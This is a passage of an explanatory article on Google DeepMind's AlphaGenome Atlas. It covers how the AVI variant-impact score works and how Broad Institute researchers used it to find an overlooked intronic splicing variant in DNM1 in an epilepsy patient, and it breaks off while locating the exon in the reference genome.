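# How researchers used AlphaGenome Atlas to find a rare disease variant in the gene DNM1

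## Why do many rare genetic diseases stay unexplained after the genome is sequenced?

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of predictions for every possible change of one DNA letter in the human genome, about 9 billion in total. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 8 September 2026. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), researchers at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts had already used it on unsolved rare diseases and found a variant that earlier research had overlooked. The variant is in DNM1, a gene strongly linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

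Most patients with a rare disease who have their genome sequenced get no diagnosis from it. A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and more than 8,000 diseases meet that definition. *Exome and Genome Sequencing for the Diagnosis of Rare Diseases* (Elbracht, Krause and colleagues, 2026) estimates that together they affect 3.5 to 5% of the population, and that around 80% of cases have a single genetic cause. For most of these patients, the cause should therefore be in their DNA. The cost of sequencing a genome has also fallen, in one Danish region from $1,150 in 2021 to $475 in 2024, according to *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale* (Faergeman, Andreasen and colleagues, 2026).

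### DNA letters, genes and splicing

DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion of these letters. A single-nucleotide variant (SNV) is a change of one letter to another. Each letter can change to any of the other three, so about 9 billion SNVs are possible.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into a related molecule, RNA. If the gene encodes a protein, the cell then reads the RNA three letters at a time to build the protein. Each group of three letters, called a codon, corresponds to an amino acid, the building block of proteins, or to a stop signal. Only about 2% of the genome encodes protein in this way, and the rest is non-coding DNA. Some non-coding DNA controls when and where genes are active, and much of it lies inside genes, because the coding sequence of a human gene is usually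 split into pieces. The pieces that end up in the finished RNA are called exons, and the stretches between them, which are often far longer, are called introns.

Before the cell can make a protein it has to cut the introns out of the RNA copy and join up the exons. This is splicing, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. The splicing machinery attaches to the donor site, at the start of the intron. In nearly all introns the first two letters are GT. (RNA has a U where DNA has a T, but geneticists usually write the DNA letters.)
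2. It also attaches near the far end of the intron, at a particular A called the branch point and at the acceptor site, whose last two letters are AG.
3. It cuts the RNA at the donor site and ties the loose end of the intron to the branch point, which makes a loop.
4. It cuts again immediately after the AG of the acceptor site, joins the two exons and discards the loop.

So the next exon begins with whichever letter follows that AG. An SNV that creates a new AG a little earlier in the intron can therefore move the start of the exon. Here is an invented example, with the intron in small letters, the exon in capitals and a bar where the exon begins:

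```
usual:    ...ttgcaactcttccttctacag | GCTGAA...
variant:  ...ttgcag | ctcttccttctacagGCTGAA...
```

The variant changes one letter from A to G, which creates a new AG in the intron. If the cell uses this AG as a splice site, fifteen letters of the intron stay in the RNA. Those letters form five codons, so the protein gains five amino acids and the rest of its sequence stays the same. With fourteen or sixteen extra letters, every later codon would be misread, and the protein would probably be garbled or cut short.

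Four letters make sixteen possible pairs, so an intron of 5,000 letters contains around 300 AGs by chance alone, and the cell uses almost none of them as acceptor sites. Whether it uses a new one depends on the surrounding letters, the distance to the branch point and competition from the normal acceptor site. A new AG is therefore easy to find in a patient's sequence, but it is much harder to tell whether it matters.

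Cells can also splice the same gene in more than one way, for example by skipping an exon or using a different acceptor site. The different proteins that result are called isoforms. The proportions of isoforms vary between tissues, and the brain makes many that are scarce or absent elsewhere.

A blood sample is enough for reading a patient's genome, since nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA. To see whether a variant disturbs splicing, however, a laboratory has to look at RNA, and blood cells contain only the RNA that blood cells make. If a variant creates a false splice site that affects an exon only neurons use, it will show up in the patient's blood DNA, but the blood RNA will look normal. Doctors rarely take brain tissue from a child to check for such an effect. Immune disorders are an exception because, as Faergeman and colleagues point out, the relevant white blood cells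 are easy to obtain, unlike the relevant tissue in many other disorders.

### From millions of variants to a few candidates

Everyone's genome differs from the standard reference sequence in many places, called variants. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 900,000 genomes from two large research cohorts, one British and one American, and found 4.3 to 5.3 million variants in the average person. About 1.5% of them were rare, with a frequency below 1% in the cohort. That is roughly 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants per person, nearly all of them harmless.

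No clinician can review that many variants, so laboratories filter them. The largest published example is the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) covers 29,405 of its patients. The project's software applies three filters that most laboratories use in some form, and a fourth, based on effect on protein, that matters a great deal for non-coding DNA.

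The simplest filter is rarity. A variant that causes a severe childhood disease cannot be common in the general population, so the software looks up each variant's frequency in reference databases. For dominant diseases, which require only one altered copy of a gene, it discards variants with a frequency of 0.1% or more. For recessive diseases, which require two altered copies, the limit is 1%. How well the filter works depends on the quality of the databases. Patients of East African ancestry had nearly three times as many variants left for review as patients of European ancestry, and Tallman and colleagues attribute this partly to reference data that group diverse African populations together.

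Comparing a patient's genome with those of relatives can narrow the search far more. If a child has a dominant disease and both parents are healthy, the cause is often a new mutation that neither parent carries. Each child has few new mutations. *A sibling study of variation in parental mutation rates* (2026) found an average of about 43 new SNVs per child in British families and 57 in American ones, excluding regions of the genome that are hard to read accurately. But parents are not always available. At the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, only 10% of the 11,274 analyses in the general genetics service used a family-based approach, according to *The genomic medicine center Karolinska 10-year report on genome sequencing* (Lindstrand, Lagerstedt-Robinson and colleagues, 2026).

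The third filter selects variants by gene. Laboratories keep lists, called panels, of genes with an established link to a type of illness, and set aside variants in other genes. Even a panel can be long, and Karolinska's for intellectual disability has 1,567 genes. In *A genomic strategy for precision medicine in rare diseases* (2025), each patient started with roughly 9,000 to 11,000 variants in a broad set of disease genes. Panels matched to the patient's symptoms removed 68 to 99% of the variants under consideration, and further filters left between 0 and 11.

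The remaining variants are the candidates. Specialists compare them with the patient's symptoms and the scientific literature, then assign each to one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Usually, only variants in the last two classes count as a diagnosis.

### How many patients get a diagnosis

In routine care, sequencing leads to a diagnosis for between a fifth and a third of patients. Karolinska diagnosed 22.6% of 15,644 patients referred between 2015 and 2023. The Danish programme diagnosed 20% of 2,317 patients, ranging from 6% of children with cancer to 60% of patients with skin disorders. For epilepsy patients, its rate was between 23% and 28%. *PFMG2025* (Abadie, Abderrahmane and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 30.6% across 12,737 results from France's national programme, though these include results for people with a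 suspected inherited risk of cancer.

Elbracht and colleagues, at the university hospital in Aachen, diagnosed 30% of 360 patients. They counted slightly more generously because they included some variants that were still formally classified as of uncertain significance but fitted the patient very well.

Much of the variation in diagnosis rates comes from who gets tested. A meta-analysis of 55 studies, *Diagnostic and clinical utility of exome sequencing and chromosomal microarray in children* (2025), found a pooled diagnosis rate of 37% in children with developmental delay or intellectual disability, a group in which single-gene causes are common. The review *From Single Cells to Diagnosis* (2026) gives rates of 20 to 25% for routine practice and 30 to 35% for research cohorts that doctors selected because they strongly suspected a rare disease. Broader referral criteria in routine practice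 probably explain part of that gap.

The meta-analysis figure is for exome sequencing, which reads only the exons and their immediate surroundings. Genome sequencing reads nearly everything, about fifty times as much DNA, but so far its advantage has been small. The Aachen researchers found that the exome portion of the data would have been enough for 100 of their 108 diagnoses. The other eight needed the rest of the genome, and some of those involved large rearrangements or repeated sequences, which exome sequencing detects poorly, rather than single-letter changes.

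Non-coding variants account for only some of the unsolved cases. Some patients do not have a single-gene disease. Others have a variant in a gene not yet linked to their illness, and these cases can become solvable without new sequencing. Elbracht and colleagues cite a European project, Solve-RD, in which systematic reanalysis of old exome data solved 8.4% of previously undiagnosed cases, and 12.6% with the help of specialist panels. In their own genome study, 18 of the 69 people who had already had an exome analysis received a diagnosis. Only eight diagnoses in the whole study required the genome, so at least ten of those 18 must have involved variants that an exome can reveal.

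### Why non-coding variants are often set aside

Laboratories mostly do not look for non-coding causes, so the small advantage of genome sequencing does not show that such causes are rare. The British software keeps only variants with a predicted effect on protein, even for patients whose entire genome has been sequenced. Karolinska's standard filter similarly keeps variants in exons and at splice sites. Staff there also check introns within 20 letters of an exon. Deeper in the introns, they consider variants already listed in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories deposit their findings. They examine all rare intronic variants only when the symptoms point to one or two specific genes.

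Suppose a patient has epilepsy and developmental delay, symptoms that fit hundreds of genes, and the cause is a previously unreported SNV 200 letters inside an intron. The sequencing machine will record the variant correctly, but under rules like these a specialist will ordinarily never see it. In Aachen, only one of the 108 diagnoses involved a deep intronic splicing variant, defined there as one more than 15 letters from an exon. That number is best read as a minimum, and no one knows how many more a thorough search would find.

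Laboratories work this way because the effects of non-coding variants are harder to predict. With a coding variant, a geneticist can look up the altered codon and see which amino acid changes, or whether the protein stops early. Non-coding DNA has no such lookup table. According to the genomics blog Switzerland Omics (2026), one changed letter there may affect the binding of proteins that switch genes on, the packaging of the DNA, the amount of RNA that the cell makes, or splicing, and the effect may occur only in a particular cell type. Software that predicts splicing errors has existed for years, but Karolinska uses it mainly to assess variants that someone has already noticed.

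Most of a person's 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants are non-coding, and adding them to the review list would also make the few plausible candidates harder to find. Each suspicious variant would need a laboratory test, often in a tissue that doctors cannot sample. Without that test, most would be classified as variants of uncertain significance, which help families little and take up specialists' time. Karolinska generally leaves such variants out of its reports for patients tested with its large panels, even when the variants lie in coding DNA.

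Google DeepMind says it is practically impossible to test all 9 billion possible single-nucleotide variants in the laboratory. To include non-coding variants in routine searches, laboratories first need a way to rank the tens of thousands that a patient carries, so that people have a manageable number to check.

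## How does AlphaGenome Atlas score a variant?

The Atlas ranks variants in two stages. First, AlphaGenome, a model that predicts from DNA sequence how cells regulate and splice genes, estimates the effects of each letter change as thousands of numbers. A much smaller model then combines a summary of those numbers with other evidence to produce the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, a single number that ranks a variant against all other possible SNVs. Jun Cheng, Kyle Taylor, Lauren Nicolaisen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in a manuscript also titled *AlphaGenome Atlas*, and Switzerland Omics has published a detailed account of it.

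### From sequence to predicted effect

AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA up to 1 million letters long and predicts the results of thousands of different laboratory experiments on it. Google DeepMind trained it on the human and mouse genomes and on laboratory measurements from many tissues and cell types. Each prediction is a track, a row of numbers along the DNA for one type of measurement in one type of cell. One track might show how much RNA liver cells make from each position, and another how tightly neurons pack the same DNA.

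Earlier models made coarser predictions from longer inputs, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), the Nature paper that describes AlphaGenome. Predicting splicing requires both a long input and fine detail. A splice site that moves by one letter can garble the rest of the protein, but the two ends of an intron may be many thousands of letters apart, and the DNA that controls a gene can be even further away.

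To score an SNV, the model runs twice. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the steps:

1. AlphaGenome predicts the tracks for the reference sequence around the variant.
2. It predicts them again for the same sequence with one letter changed.
3. The software keeps only the positions that matter for the type of measurement, such as a gene's exons when the measurement is the amount of RNA.
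4. It reduces those positions to a single number for each track and compares the two versions.

For DNA accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is to the proteins that bind it, the software uses the 501 letters centred on the variant. It adds up the predicted signal for each version of the sequence, adds 1 to each total and takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. If the total falls from 299 to 149, the ratio is 150/300 and the score is −1, so the model predicts that the variant halves accessibility in that cell type. These settings are for AlphaGenome 2, a newer version of the model. The original version also compared predictions for changed and unchanged sequences (Google DeepMind, 2025).

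Since the calculation needs only the sequence, it works for variants that no one has recorded. That matters for rare diseases, where the cause may be a new mutation. But the score is the difference between two predictions, not two measurements. If the model has learned a wrong rule about some stretch of DNA, the score there will be wrong too, and nothing in the score will show the error.

### How AlphaGenome predicts splicing

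Splicing errors can cause many rare diseases, including spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis. AlphaGenome makes three kinds of prediction about splicing, which Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* describes:

- **Splice sites:** the probability that each letter marks a donor site, an acceptor site or neither.
- **Splice site usage:** how often cells use a site, as a fraction.
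- **Splice junctions:** how strongly cells join a particular donor site to a particular acceptor site. The model expresses this as a number of RNA reads, the short pieces of sequence that come out of a sequencing machine. A read that runs from one exon into another shows that a cell joined the two.

Junctions are harder to predict than the other two because each joins two positions that may be far apart. *AlphaGenome Evolution*, a blog post about the model's design, explains that a separate part of the network finds candidate donor and acceptor sites and calculates a count for each pair. The model can therefore predict exon connections that do not occur in normal cells.

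Take again the invented intron in which a change from A to G creates a new AG, fifteen letters before the normal start of the exon. Suppose AlphaGenome makes the following predictions:

| Prediction | Reference sequence | Changed sequence | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the new AG is an acceptor site | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Fraction of the time that cells use it | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
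| Reads joining the previous exon to it | 2 | 110 | 4.0 (natural logarithm of 110/2) |

In this example, the new AG closely resembles an acceptor site, but cells use it only about half the time because the normal site still competes with it. Roughly half of the protein copies would gain five amino acids, and the rest would be normal.

Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend combining the largest change of each kind, after dividing the junction score by 5. A probability or a fraction can change by at most 1, but a logarithm can change by much more, so without the division the junction score would probably outweigh the other two. Here the division reduces it to 0.8.

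For splice sites and their usage, the software searches the whole gene, including introns, for the largest change. A false splice site 200 letters inside an intron, where Karolinska's standard filter would usually miss it, can therefore score as highly as one next to an exon. AlphaGenome also makes predictions for tissues that doctors cannot easily sample, such as the brain.

The splicing scores measure the size of a change but not its direction. A high score could mean that the variant creates a false splice site, destroys a normal one or shifts the balance between two existing sites. These changes can affect the protein very differently, and a researcher can only tell them apart by checking the predictions for each position.

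### What the Atlas contains

AlphaGenome takes about a second to score a variant, so one copy of the model would take around 285 years to score 9 billion variants. Google DeepMind scored them once and stored the results, so researchers can look up a variant without running the model.

The calculation covers all three possible letter substitutions at each position in the reference genome. The Atlas also includes more than 100 million insertions and deletions observed in people, which are variants where a genome has gained or lost a few letters. A complete set would be infeasible because each extra inserted letter multiplies the number of possible insertions by four.

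The Atlas holds about 27,000 predictions for the average variant, according to Switzerland Omics. About 15,000 of them describe how much the variant changes a measurement. The rest show how strong the signal is to begin with, because a doubling matters less if a gene is almost silent in that tissue. Across 9 billion SNVs, that makes roughly 240 trillion predictions. The dataset takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. According to Google DeepMind, that is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database, its collection of more than 200 million predicted protein structures.

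A laboratory that only wants to rank a patient's variants needs far less data. The file of AVI scores for all SNVs is 88.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and a separate file of splicing scores is 20.6 gigabytes. Software can match either file against a list of the patient's variants. Geneticists have used precomputed scores for years, as Switzerland Omics points out. CADD is an older general-purpose score for how damaging a variant is likely to be, and SpliceAI predicts effects on splicing. The Atlas is new mainly in how many molecular effects and tissues it covers for practically every possible SNV.

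The Atlas predicts the effect of only one change at a time, always in the reference genome. A real patient has millions of variants. If a second one nearby has already weakened the normal splice site, the cell might use a false site more often than the Atlas predicts. In *DeepMind's new genome "atlas" maps the effects of 9 billion human gene mutations*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, Wen Lele (2026) reported that Žiga Avsec, who leads the AlphaGenome team, stressed that the stored predictions do not directly capture such combinations. Avsec said that statistical methods can try to account for them.

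Google DeepMind has since improved the underlying model. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced the new version in *AlphaGenome 2* on 11 November 2026, two months after the Atlas came out. The new model takes a tissue, cell type or cell state as an input along with the sequence, and predicts effects on gene activity in individual cell types much more accurately. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that when the model is set so that 90% of its positive calls are correct, it finds twice as many of the variants that change gene activity in specific cell types.

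That paper comes with precomputed scores for 7 million common variants. Common variants are useful for studying widespread conditions, but rare disease laboratories discard them at the start. For a rare SNV, the resource to use is still the Atlas, which contains predictions from the original AlphaGenome.

### How AVI combines the evidence

Even an expert cannot review 27,000 numbers for each of a patient's variants. Before the Atlas, about 9,000 researchers had obtained AlphaGenome predictions through a programming interface. They kept asking for something simpler, a single score to tell them whether a variant was worth a closer look, Google DeepMind's product manager Dhavi Hariharan said in Wen's article. AVI was the response. It uses 18 inputs:

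| Source of the inputs | Number | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 10 | DNA accessibility (two laboratory methods), binding of proteins that switch genes on or off, chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, where RNA copying starts (two methods), amount of RNA, where the RNA ends, splicing, and contacts between distant parts of the DNA |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Predicted harm from swapping one amino acid for another |
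| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | Whether the variant creates an early stop or shifts the reading of codons, removes the start signal, or removes the normal stop signal |
| Conservation | 2 | How little the position has changed during evolution, from comparisons of 470 and 241 genomes |
| Insertion and deletion flags | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion |

AlphaMissense, an earlier Google DeepMind model, covers only changes to proteins, so it and the protein-disruption flags don't apply to an SNV deep in an intron. The insertion and deletion flags are zero for any SNV. The score for a deep intronic SNV therefore depends on twelve inputs, the ten from AlphaGenome and the two conservation measures.

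The ten AlphaGenome inputs heavily compress the original predictions. For example, all the information about splicing is reduced to one number, so researchers can't tell from it whether the effect occurs in the brain or the liver. This compression makes AVI easy to use for a first search, and the details are still in the Atlas for following up a particular variant.

Sixteen of the inputs describe biology, and the other two are the insertion and deletion flags. To get a raw score, the model multiplies each of the sixteen by a weight and adds up the results:

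```
raw score = sum of [(fixed weight + variant-specific weight) × input]
            + adjustments
```

The fixed weights are the same for every variant. A small neural network calculates the variant-specific weights from all 18 inputs. The adjustments include a correction for insertions and deletions, which doesn't apply to SNVs.

In an invented example with just two inputs, a variant has a splicing value of 0.9 and a conservation value of 0.2. Both inputs have a fixed weight of 1, and for this combination of values the network adds 3 to the splicing weight and 0.5 to the conservation weight. Splicing then contributes 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 3.6 and conservation contributes 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.3, for a total of 3.9 before adjustments. The same conservation value could contribute more in another variant if that variant's other inputs led the network to give conservation more weight.

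The AVI design is a compromise between a model with only fixed weights and an ordinary neural network. A fixed-weight model would be easier to follow, but it would treat conservation the same way whatever the other evidence showed. An ordinary neural network could take the other evidence into account, but it would be harder to see how its inputs led to its output. AVI's network is very small by current standards, with two layers of 16 or 32 units each. Google DeepMind trained many versions with different settings and selected six, and the released raw score is the average of their results.

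### Why the training data contain no diagnoses

The model learned its weights from examples of harmful and harmless variants. ClinVar lists variants classified as pathogenic or benign, but training on them would have two drawbacks. Laboratories mostly examine coding DNA, so the model would learn mainly about coding variants. Specialists also rely on conservation and population frequency when they classify a variant, so the model might partly learn to copy their methods.

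Cheng and colleagues used natural selection as a guide instead. People with a seriously damaging variant have fewer children on average, so the variant tends to stay rare. The researchers took variants from gnomAD, a public database of variant frequencies, and labelled those with a frequency below 0.1% "proxy impactful" and the more common ones "proxy neutral". For each variant, they used a conservative estimate of its frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. A variant that is common in one population therefore counts as proxy neutral even if it is rare everywhere else.

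These labels are often wrong for individual variants, because nearly all rare variants are harmless. Many are rare only because the mutation happened recently. But the model can still learn from the labels if damaging variants make up a larger share of the rare group than of the common group. Suppose that 2% of the rare variants have a strong predicted effect on splicing, compared with 0.5% of the more common ones. Training would then increase the weight on splicing. Switzerland Omics calls the 0.1% limit pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, since frequency has no natural dividing line.

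The model could also have relied on differences in mutation rates to tell the two groups apart. Some combinations of letters mutate much more often than others, which affects how common the resulting variants are, whether or not they are harmful. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the groups by the type of letter change and the letters on either side. There are six types of change when the two strands of DNA are treated as equivalent, with four possible letters before the variant and four after it, making 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 categories. For insertions and deletions of up to ten letters, they balanced the groups by length.

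AVI's training data affects which diseases it is likely to suit. Natural selection acts strongly on dominant diseases that begin in infancy, because few patients have children. It acts weakly on diseases of old age and on recessive variants, which most carriers pass on without becoming ill. AVI is therefore likely to work best for severe, dominant childhood diseases such as DNM1 epilepsy.

### What the number means

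The raw score has no natural unit, so Google DeepMind converts it into a rank among all the SNVs that it scored:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of SNVs that rank as high or higher)

For a variant in the top 0.1%, the share is 0.001. Its base-10 logarithm is −3, and multiplying by −10 gives an AVI of 30. Each extra 10 points makes the group ten times smaller:

| AVI score | Position among all possible SNVs | Approximate number of SNVs at or above it |
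|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 10% | 900 million |
| 20 | Top 1% | 90 million |
| 30 | Top 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | Top 0.01% | 900,000 |

An AVI of 20 means that 99% of possible SNVs rank lower, not that the variant is 99% likely to cause disease. The scale is easy to misread because geneticists use the same formula to score sequencing quality, where a 20 means that the machine is 99% likely to have read a DNA letter correctly.

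The difference is large in practice. An average person has 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants. If their scores were distributed like those of all possible SNVs, 650 to 800 would have an AVI of at least 20, and 65 to 80 would have at least 30. A single-gene disease is usually caused by one or two of a patient's variants. Even if the cause is in the top 1%, any one variant from that group has well under a 1% chance of being responsible. The true counts will differ somewhat because natural selection has already removed many damaging variants from the population, but they would have to differ enormously for 99% to be a reasonable reading.

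AVI is much more informative when combined with the filters that laboratories already use. A child has about 50 SNVs that neither parent carries. Under the same assumption, only about one child in twenty would by chance have an AVI of 30 or more among them. If a patient does have such a variant, and it lies in a gene that fits the symptoms, it deserves a close look. AVI does not account for symptoms or family, because its inputs describe only the variant. A variant therefore gets the same score in a healthy adult as in a child with epilepsy.

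### How feature attributions explain a score

For each score, the Atlas provides feature attributions, which show how much each kind of evidence contributed. These help distinguish variants that have the same score for different reasons. For example, two variants could both have an AVI of 30, one because it destroys a splice site and the other because it changes an important amino acid. The attributions are the largest of the three downloadable files, at 283.9 gigabytes.

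Google DeepMind calculates them with SHAP, a standard technique for explaining a model's output. It comes from a game theory method for sharing a payout fairly among players who worked together. The basic procedure is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much each one changes the score, and average that input's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model has two inputs, splicing and conservation, and its score starts from a baseline of 0. The score is 2 with splicing alone, 1 with conservation alone, and 5 with both. Splicing raises the score by 2 if it is added first and by 4, from 1 to 5, if it is added second. Its attribution is the average, 3. Conservation raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its attribution is 2. The attributions add up to the full score of 5, including the 2 extra points that appear only when both inputs are present.

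The attributions help researchers decide what to investigate next. If most of a variant's score comes from splicing, they can check AlphaGenome's splicing predictions to see which splice site appears or disappears, work out how that would affect the protein, and design a laboratory test for that effect. A high score alone would give them much less idea of what to test, or in which kind of cell.

An attribution is only as reliable as the predictions behind the score it explains. A large share for splicing means that the predicted change in splicing raised the variant's rank. If AlphaGenome has predicted a splice site that real cells don't use, the attribution will still credit splicing. The shares are also harder to interpret when two kinds of evidence overlap. Evolution tends to preserve working splice sites, so a variant that destroys one will often have high values for both splicing and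 conservation, and SHAP will divide the credit between them. If a variant instead creates a false splice site in the middle of an intron, conservation may add little, because the letters there may have changed freely during evolution. The variant's rank will then depend almost entirely on whether AlphaGenome has predicted the splicing correctly.

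## What did the collaborators investigate, and what did the Atlas identify?

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria at the Broad Institute used AVI scores to re-examine patients whose illnesses earlier research had not explained. In a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, the scores led them to one changed letter in an intron of DNM1. AlphaGenome predicted that this change creates a false splice site, which adds 13 amino acids to the protein.

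### The collaborators and their unsolved cases

Covill and O'Donnell-Luria worked with the GREGoR Consortium (Genomics Research to Elucidate the Genetics of Rare Diseases), a US research network for rare diseases that standard tests have not explained. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, funds the consortium.

The consortium described its work in *GREGoR* (2024), which Nature later published. Its members study thousands of difficult cases and test new sequencing and analysis methods on them, so that hospitals can adopt the useful ones sooner. *GREGoR* reports data from more than 7,500 people in more than 3,000 families, which researchers worldwide can use through an online platform, AnVIL. This suits a resource like the Atlas, because anyone with access to a stored genome can look up the scores without taking a new sample.

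Most of these families had already had clinical genetic testing, usually exome sequencing, without getting a diagnosis. Because ordinary testing finds many of the patients with an easily visible cause, the remaining cases are harder than average and somewhat more likely to have a non-coding cause, though perhaps not by much. In the Aachen study, sequencing the rest of the genome led to a diagnosis in only eight of the 260 cases that the exome data would have left unsolved, so a team searching for non-coding causes should still expect to find nothing in many patients.

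Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune magazine article *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* that Google DeepMind gave several scientists access to the Atlas before its release. Covill and O'Donnell-Luria also coauthored the Atlas manuscript, so the DNM1 result came from within the project rather than from a test by an independent group.

Kahn says the team re-examined "several unsolved cases". Neither Kahn nor Google DeepMind says exactly how many there were or how many produced a convincing candidate, and the DNM1 case is the only one either describes in detail. One success in three cases would be remarkable, while one in thirty would be closer to what other methods achieve when researchers reanalyse old data. The DNM1 case can show that the method is able to find a variant of this kind, but not how often it succeeds.

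### The patient and the earlier tests

In an epileptic encephalopathy, frequent seizures and abnormal electrical activity in the brain make the patient's development or mental abilities worse, on top of any harm from the underlying cause. These disorders usually begin in infancy or childhood. Many genes can cause them, so the symptoms alone rarely point to one gene. DNM1, which was already known to cause these disorders, encodes dynamin-1, a protein that nerve cells need to recycle the small sacs that store their chemical signals.

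Google DeepMind and Kahn do not give the patient's age or sex, describe the seizures, or say whether the parents had their genomes sequenced. Withholding some of these details is normal, since a few can be enough to identify someone with a very rare disease.

Researchers had studied the case before but overlooked the variant, according to Google DeepMind. They had also sequenced RNA from the patient's blood, a test that can reveal splicing errors. Kahn reports that the result was inconclusive because blood cells barely produce the affected part of the gene.

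The affected part is next to exon 10a, one of two alternative exons that cells can use at this point in DNM1. *A recurrent de novo splice site variant involving DNM1 exon 10a* (Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2022) found that the main DNM1 transcript, or RNA copy of the gene, in children's brains includes exon 10a. Blood was therefore poorly suited to detecting an error in this exon.

A blood sample can contribute very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a brain sample yields 400 reads that run into exon 10a and a blood sample yields two. The patient has one normal and one altered copy of DNM1, and cells use the false splice site for half of the RNA from the altered copy. A quarter of the reads should then show the error. About 100 of the brain reads would be abnormal, which would be easy to detect. With only two reads from the blood, there is a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75)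 that neither is abnormal. Even if one is, it could come from an ordinary splicing mistake that healthy cells also make.

RNA sequencing may miss isoforms that cells make in small amounts, as *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* points out. It can also miss faulty RNA that cells destroy before anyone can measure it, which often happens when a splicing error introduces an early stop signal. The second problem probably did not arise here, because AlphaGenome predicted a longer protein rather than a shorter one.

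### Ranking millions of variants

*一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病* (Liu, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, quotes a statement in Chinese from Covill describing a two-step search. The team first used the precomputed AVI scores to decide which of the patient's millions of variants to look at, then opened individual variants in the Atlas to see their predicted effects. Covill said the combination offers both breadth and precision.

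Software first looks up the patient's variants in the AVI file and sorts them by score. AVI scores coding and non-coding variants on the same scale, so a variant in an intron can be ranked against one that changes an amino acid.

Sorting alone would leave too many variants, so a team would normally combine AVI with other filters. Neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn says which ones the Broad researchers used. The following calculation is only an illustration, with an arbitrary AVI limit of 30 and the list of 1,567 genes that Karolinska uses for intellectual disability:

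| Filter | Variants left |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 to 5.3 million |
| Frequency below 1% | 65,000 to 80,000 |
| AVI of 30 or more | 65 to 80 |
| In one of the 1,567 genes | 5 or 6 |

The third row assumes that a patient's rare variants have the same spread of scores as all possible SNVs. The last row assumes that the high-scoring variants all lie in genes and are spread evenly among the roughly 20,000 that encode proteins, so about 8% of the variants fall in genes on the list. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the calculation shows how a search of the whole genome can end with a few variants that a specialist could review in an afternoon.

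The search would have been easier still with the parents' genomes, which would have narrowed it to about 50 new SNVs. GREGoR averages about two and a half people per family, so it holds relatives' genomes for many patients. Whether it did for this patient greatly affects how much AVI contributed, because picking one variant out of 50 is much easier than picking one out of 65,000.

Google DeepMind's announcement, Kahn's article and the analysis by Switzerland Omics do not give the variant's score or its rank among the patient's variants, which would help to settle this. If it ranked first out of millions, AVI was the main reason the team found it, but if it ranked 400th, the team must have relied heavily on other filters, above all on knowing that DNM1 can cause this type of illness. In either case, someone had to connect the gene to the patient's symptoms, because AVI contains no information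 about symptoms.

It is also unclear whether AVI was necessary. SpliceAI, an older tool for predicting splicing errors, can score variants in introns too. Google DeepMind does not say whether anyone had run it on this patient's genome, or what score it would have given the variant.

### What the splicing share means

In the second step, the researchers examined what contributed to the variant's score. Splicing accounted for 69% of it, according to Kahn. If the raw score were, hypothetically, 5 points above the model's baseline, splicing would account for about 3.5 of those points.

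The 69% is the share of the variant's score that comes from splicing. It is not the probability that the variant disturbs splicing, or the fraction of RNA that cells splice incorrectly. A variant with a very low score could also get 69% of it from splicing. The percentage is informative here because the variant had already stood out in the ranking.

Kahn does not break down the other 31%. Because the variant is in an intron, the 31% probably came from conservation and AlphaGenome's other predictions, such as the amount of RNA. Evolution often preserves the parts of introns next to alternative exons because these parts help cells choose between the exons, so conservation may have raised the score somewhat.

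Because the share for splicing was large, the researchers turned to AlphaGenome's detailed splicing predictions. These showed a new splice site that would extend the protein, in a version of the gene that Kahn describes as found only in the brain. The team also had reason to doubt the blood result, because the predicted error was in an exon that blood cells hardly use.

The Atlas supplied a detailed hypothesis about how the variant works, and the researchers then needed laboratory screens to test it in real cells. At this stage of the work, the predictions were closer to the "crucial supporting evidence" for solving the case that Google DeepMind described in a shorter post than to the claim in its longer announcement that they "showed exactly how the variant functioned".

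### Where the variant is

Switzerland Omics takes an example from the Atlas manuscript, chr9:128225994 G>A. This means that a G has changed to an A at position 128,225,994 on chromosome 9 in the current reference genome (hg38). Its position makes it almost certainly the patient's variant, although Switzerland Omics does not say so.

To see why, one needs to know where exon 10a begins. Two entries in the Leiden Open Variation Database (LOVD), a public collection of variants, provide the answer:

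1. LOVD's *Variant #0000904735* (2022) places letter 1,202 of the coding sequence at position 128,226,040, in the DNM1 transcript that includes exon 10a.
2. LOVD's *Variant #0000904730* (2022) describes an intronic variant eight letters before letter 1,197, so letter 1,197 must be the first letter of exon 10a.
3. Letter 1,197 comes five letters before letter 1,202, so exon 10a begins at position 128,226,035.
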